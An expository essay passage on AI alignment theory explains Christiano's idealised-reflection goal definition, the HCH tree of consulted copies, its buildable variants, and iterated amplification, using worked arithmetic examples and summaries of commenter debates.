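Christiano's informal descriptions often sound like instructions. When he announced the essay, he spoke of "taking an emulation of a human, putting it in a hypothetical environment", and adopting whatever values it decides on. When a reader worried about spending a century in a box, he replied that "we put you in an environment with unlimited computational power". In a later comment, he described the approach as "actually seeing what a person would do" in a favourable environment.

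This doesn't mean Christiano was confused. Mathematicians also write "take a number and add up its divisors" about numbers far too large for anyone to do it. In the abstract of his essay, Christiano calls the construction a "precise specification of a goal", and in the essay he explains how an AI can act on beliefs about U. *Indirect decision theory* defines U as how good the designers would judge a world to be after idealised reflection, which is hard to mistake for a laboratory procedure. But the livelier wording may well have misled people who read the announcement and skipped the essay. In 2012, one reader asked him for an informal summary for such people.

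The proposal's nicknames probably added to the confusion, because they sound like a real place with somebody inside. Some readers called it "Paul-boxing", and Bostrom called one half of it, the idea of putting a person in a box and modelling their inputs and outputs, the "crypt". Christiano later wrote that the box had never really been necessary.

In the same comment, Christiano responded to the objection that minds are fragile, meaning that a slightly wrong simulation soon behaves badly. Fragility makes the procedure harder, because a team would have to keep an emulation working for a century. Christiano argued that it helps the definition by making a person easier to specify, because a wrong model soon makes a wrong prediction, and observations of the person then rule that model out. This seems right about errors that show up during the recording, but it doesn't exclude a program that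 matches the whole recording and goes wrong afterwards.

### "How long do we run the simulation?"

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the 2023 essay that compares U to a count of primes, is harder to classify. It correctly presents U as a definition, but then objects that the proposal merely replaces the question of right and wrong with "how long do we run the simulation?", and that nobody has strong enough intuitions to answer this.

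The word "run" is a slip, but the objection holds without it. Let U₁₀₀ be the goal the subject would settle on after a hundred years of reflection, and U₁₀₀₀ the goal after a thousand. Suppose the subject would want to dam the valley after a hundred years but protect it after a thousand. An AI with the goal U₁₀₀ would build the dam and an AI with U₁₀₀₀ would not, even though nobody has simulated any of the reflection. The length of the reflection is part of the definition, and choosing it is a moral choice.

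The essay allows that the subject's views might stabilise in the long run, which would make the exact number unimportant. But that could depend on other choices, such as whether the surroundings include occasional "stress-test" events. The objection is weaker against Christiano's own version, in which the subject works for as long as necessary and decides when to stop. The designers then have to trust that decision.

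Another passage in the essay comes closer to real confusion. The essay cites the statistician George Box's warning that all models are wrong but some are useful. It argues that people who want a brain model they can check for themselves will have to simplify it, and that every simplification is a hidden moral decision. That applies to a team building an emulation, but in Christiano's definition nobody builds H, and the simplest program that fits the data can be as complicated as the data require. The designers still have to decide what to record, and leaving out signals from the volunteer's stomach, for example, may mean that H is never hungry.

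A comment in a later discussion of CEV is ambiguous. According to the commenter, designers must define the right goal, make the machine care about that and nothing else, and make it capable of carrying out the process "to a sufficiently good approximation". This could mean running a smaller version of the process, with ten years of reflection instead of a thousand, or estimating the result by any available method. Suppose the process is counting the primes below 2^(2^100). A smaller version is counting the primes below a million, which gives 78,498, a useless estimate of the full count. The formula x / ln x gives an excellent estimate without counting anything. The commenter probably meant estimating the result, because the commenter also asks how to ensure that the machine is good at working out what someone would have wanted.

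The misreading continued after the 2012 discussion. *The formal goal is a pointer* reports that people were still asking in 2024 how an AI could run all the simulations in QACI. These few texts show that the confusion occurs, but not how often. Most of the examples come from a single discussion, and readers who understood the proposal had less reason to comment.

### HCH: a tree of copies

The two uses of HCH are easier to confuse, because people use the name both for an ideal that nobody could run and for systems that somebody could. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018, first published in 2016) imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment"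 precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

Suppose each copy of Hugh has time for one step of arithmetic and may ask other copies two questions. The first Hugh has to work out 12 × 34 + 56 × 78, so he asks for the two products. The copy who receives 12 × 34 asks for 12 × 30 and 12 × 4. Two more copies answer 360 and 48 directly, and the copy who asked adds these to get 408. The copy who receives 56 × 78 gets 3,920 and 448 in the same way and adds them to get 4,368. The first Hugh adds 408 and 4,368 and answers 4,776. The calculation took seven copies, each of whom did one step.

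If every copy asks b questions and the tree has L levels, the number of copies is

1 + b + b² + … + b^(L−1) = (b^L − 1) / (b − 1).

With b = 2 and L = 3, this gives seven. A commenter called cousin_it asked what a tree could do with ten questions per person, ten levels and one day of thought each. Its 1,111,111,111 copies would think for about three million years in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also exchange pointers, which refer to information without writing it out. He added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it wasn't convinced, since a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus.

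Running this tree with emulations at the coarsest level would take about 10^32 operations, roughly 190,000 times the largest published estimate for a training run as of September 2025. Christiano's ideal has no bottom level, so it would take infinitely many operations.

Richard Kennaway, another commenter, asked how the recursion ever ends. If Hugh's response to a question is to pass it to the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same. In symbols, the answer to a question q is

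HCH(q) = Hugh(q, HCH),

where the right-hand side is what Hugh says when he can consult HCH. If Hugh always repeats the machine's answer, this becomes HCH(q) = HCH(q), which is true whatever the answer is. A computer that tried to run this process would never stop. As a definition, it has the different fault of allowing every possible answer.

The commenter Vaniver suggested that Hugh should answer a question if he can and otherwise split it into smaller ones, keep count of how many times someone has already split the question, and report back when he can't make progress. These rules would end the recursion for many questions. But cousin_it worried that some sets of answers might satisfy the definition and still be terrible. For example, the machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined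 unless the chain of questions always ends. He thought designers would have to work to rule out a bad solution and shouldn't count on a method to find the right one on its own.

### Versions that someone could run

Because the ideal is unattainable, Christiano also defined versions that people might build. In HCHᴾ, an algorithm P predicts how a person would answer if that person could ask HCHᴾ questions. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns to maximize a score, searches for the answer that a person would rate most highly, and the person can consult max-HCHᴬ while rating it. Another version replaces P with a prediction market.

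Christiano warned that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. An algorithm that predicts HCH treats the infinite tree as a definition and can estimate its answer by any method. HCHᴾ gives Hugh P in place of the perfect machine. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to predict less well but to be easier to implement. In the arithmetic example, suppose P is right about each copy's step 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, all seven steps come out right about 70 per cent of the time. An algorithm that predicted the ideal tree could skip the steps and calculate 4,776 directly.

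The Arbital version of *Humans consulting HCH* explains the same trade-off for max-HCHᴬ. An algorithm that maximised the score given by the ideal HCH seems much more likely to choose good actions. But nobody can find out that score, so nobody can provide the feedback that conventional training requires. Christiano said the same about U. Max-HCHᴬ avoids this problem because a living person gives the score.

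None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market it contains. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner, but the other two would fall short. He was also unsure whether they would continue to reflect the person's judgement. If Hugh won't rely on answers he can't check, the system will be less capable but more likely to serve his interests.

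### Training towards the ideal

The commenter Rafael Harth gave two reasons why real systems can only approximate HCH. Nobody has infinitely many copies of the same person, and someone would have to freeze each copy in time whenever he consulted the copies below him. A team can instead approach HCH by training models in stages, which is the idea behind iterated amplification. The first model, M₀, learns to answer as Hugh does on his own. Hugh then answers harder questions with M₀'s help, and the next model, M₁, learns to give those answers without him. The team repeats this, so that

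Mₙ ≈ Hugh with access to Mₙ₋₁.

In the arithmetic example, M₀ learns single steps such as 12 × 30. With its help Hugh can work out 12 × 34, and M₁ learns to answer questions of that kind directly. With M₁'s help he can work out 12 × 34 + 56 × 78, and M₂ learns to answer directly the kind of question that took seven copies in the tree. If every stage worked perfectly, M₉ would match the tree with ten levels. Suppose each of the ten models needs 10,000 examples and each example takes one person a day. The total is 100,000 days, or about 270 years of work, compared with three million years for the tree. A hundred people could finish it in under three years.

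Training is unlikely to work perfectly, and a mistake M₁ learns can mislead Hugh when he prepares the examples for M₂. As Harth noted, matching the infinite tree would also take infinitely many rounds of training. Iterated amplification is therefore a procedure meant to approximate an ideal. Living people answer questions and computers run the trained models, but nobody has to emulate a brain or run the tree.

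In 2021 a researcher tried to reduce confusion about HCH by separating three ways of looking at it. People can treat it as a philosophical abstraction and ask whether it captures what we mean by enlightened judgement. They can treat it as an intermediate alignment scheme, assume that its answers would be good, and ask how closely a real system could approach it and what that would take. They can also treat it as a model of computation, like a Turing machine, in which case theorists may replace Hugh with a simple algorithm and study which problems the tree can solve.

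The philosophical view is close to the definition use, and the alignment scheme is close to the procedure use. People who mix them up apply the wrong test. For example, the research organisation Ought ran experiments in which participants judged claims about a film review after seeing only one step of the argument. The results bear on what a real system of this kind could do, but not on whether Hugh's judgement deserves trust. Researchers have also asked whether an altruistic Hugh would even answer the question. If asked something trivial, he might reply with a cure for cancer because that would do more good. This is a problem for HCH as an account of enlightened judgement, even if nobody ever builds it.

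### Is HCH like one person thinking for a very long time?

Some people say HCH gives the same benefits as one human thinking for a very long time, which would make it a natural replacement for the simulated subject of 2012. In an online exchange about iterated amplification, one researcher asked where the claim of equal benefits came from and saw no reason to believe it.

Another participant explained the intuition with the example of buying a house. Someone with plenty of time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and judge each on safety, price, walkability and so on. Someone with many clones could have each clone check one feature of one neighbourhood, then have other clones combine the reports and compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods per city and 20 features per neighbourhood, there are 120,000 checks to make. If each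 takes an hour, one person would need about 60 working years, while the clones could do them all in an hour.

The researcher replied that this assumes problems divide into parts. The house hunt divides easily because a clone can check the price of a house without knowing anything about the local parks. It is much less clear that a moral question does. A person who changes their mind about the valley after twenty years may have needed to live with all the considerations at once. A copy of Hugh who works for one day can't do that, but he also doesn't have time to go mad from isolation or drift far from his original values.

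The defenders didn't claim much certainty. One said that HCH resembles a human thinking for a long time if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will. They added that the meaning of "a human thinking 10,000 years" is also unclear, and that HCH is one attempt to make it precise. Another said that the comparison doesn't have to be literally true, because the argument for safety needs only something like the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert can be as capable as an expert. The researcher found this version more sensible, because it doesn't imply that the tree and the long-lived thinker have the same structure.

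The weaker claim may be enough for a team that wants a capable system whose work it can keep checking, but not for designers who define an AI's permanent goal as whatever HCH would conclude. They need HCH's answers to moral questions to be at least as good as those a person would reach after long reflection. HCH could match an expert at drafting contracts and still fall far short of that standard.
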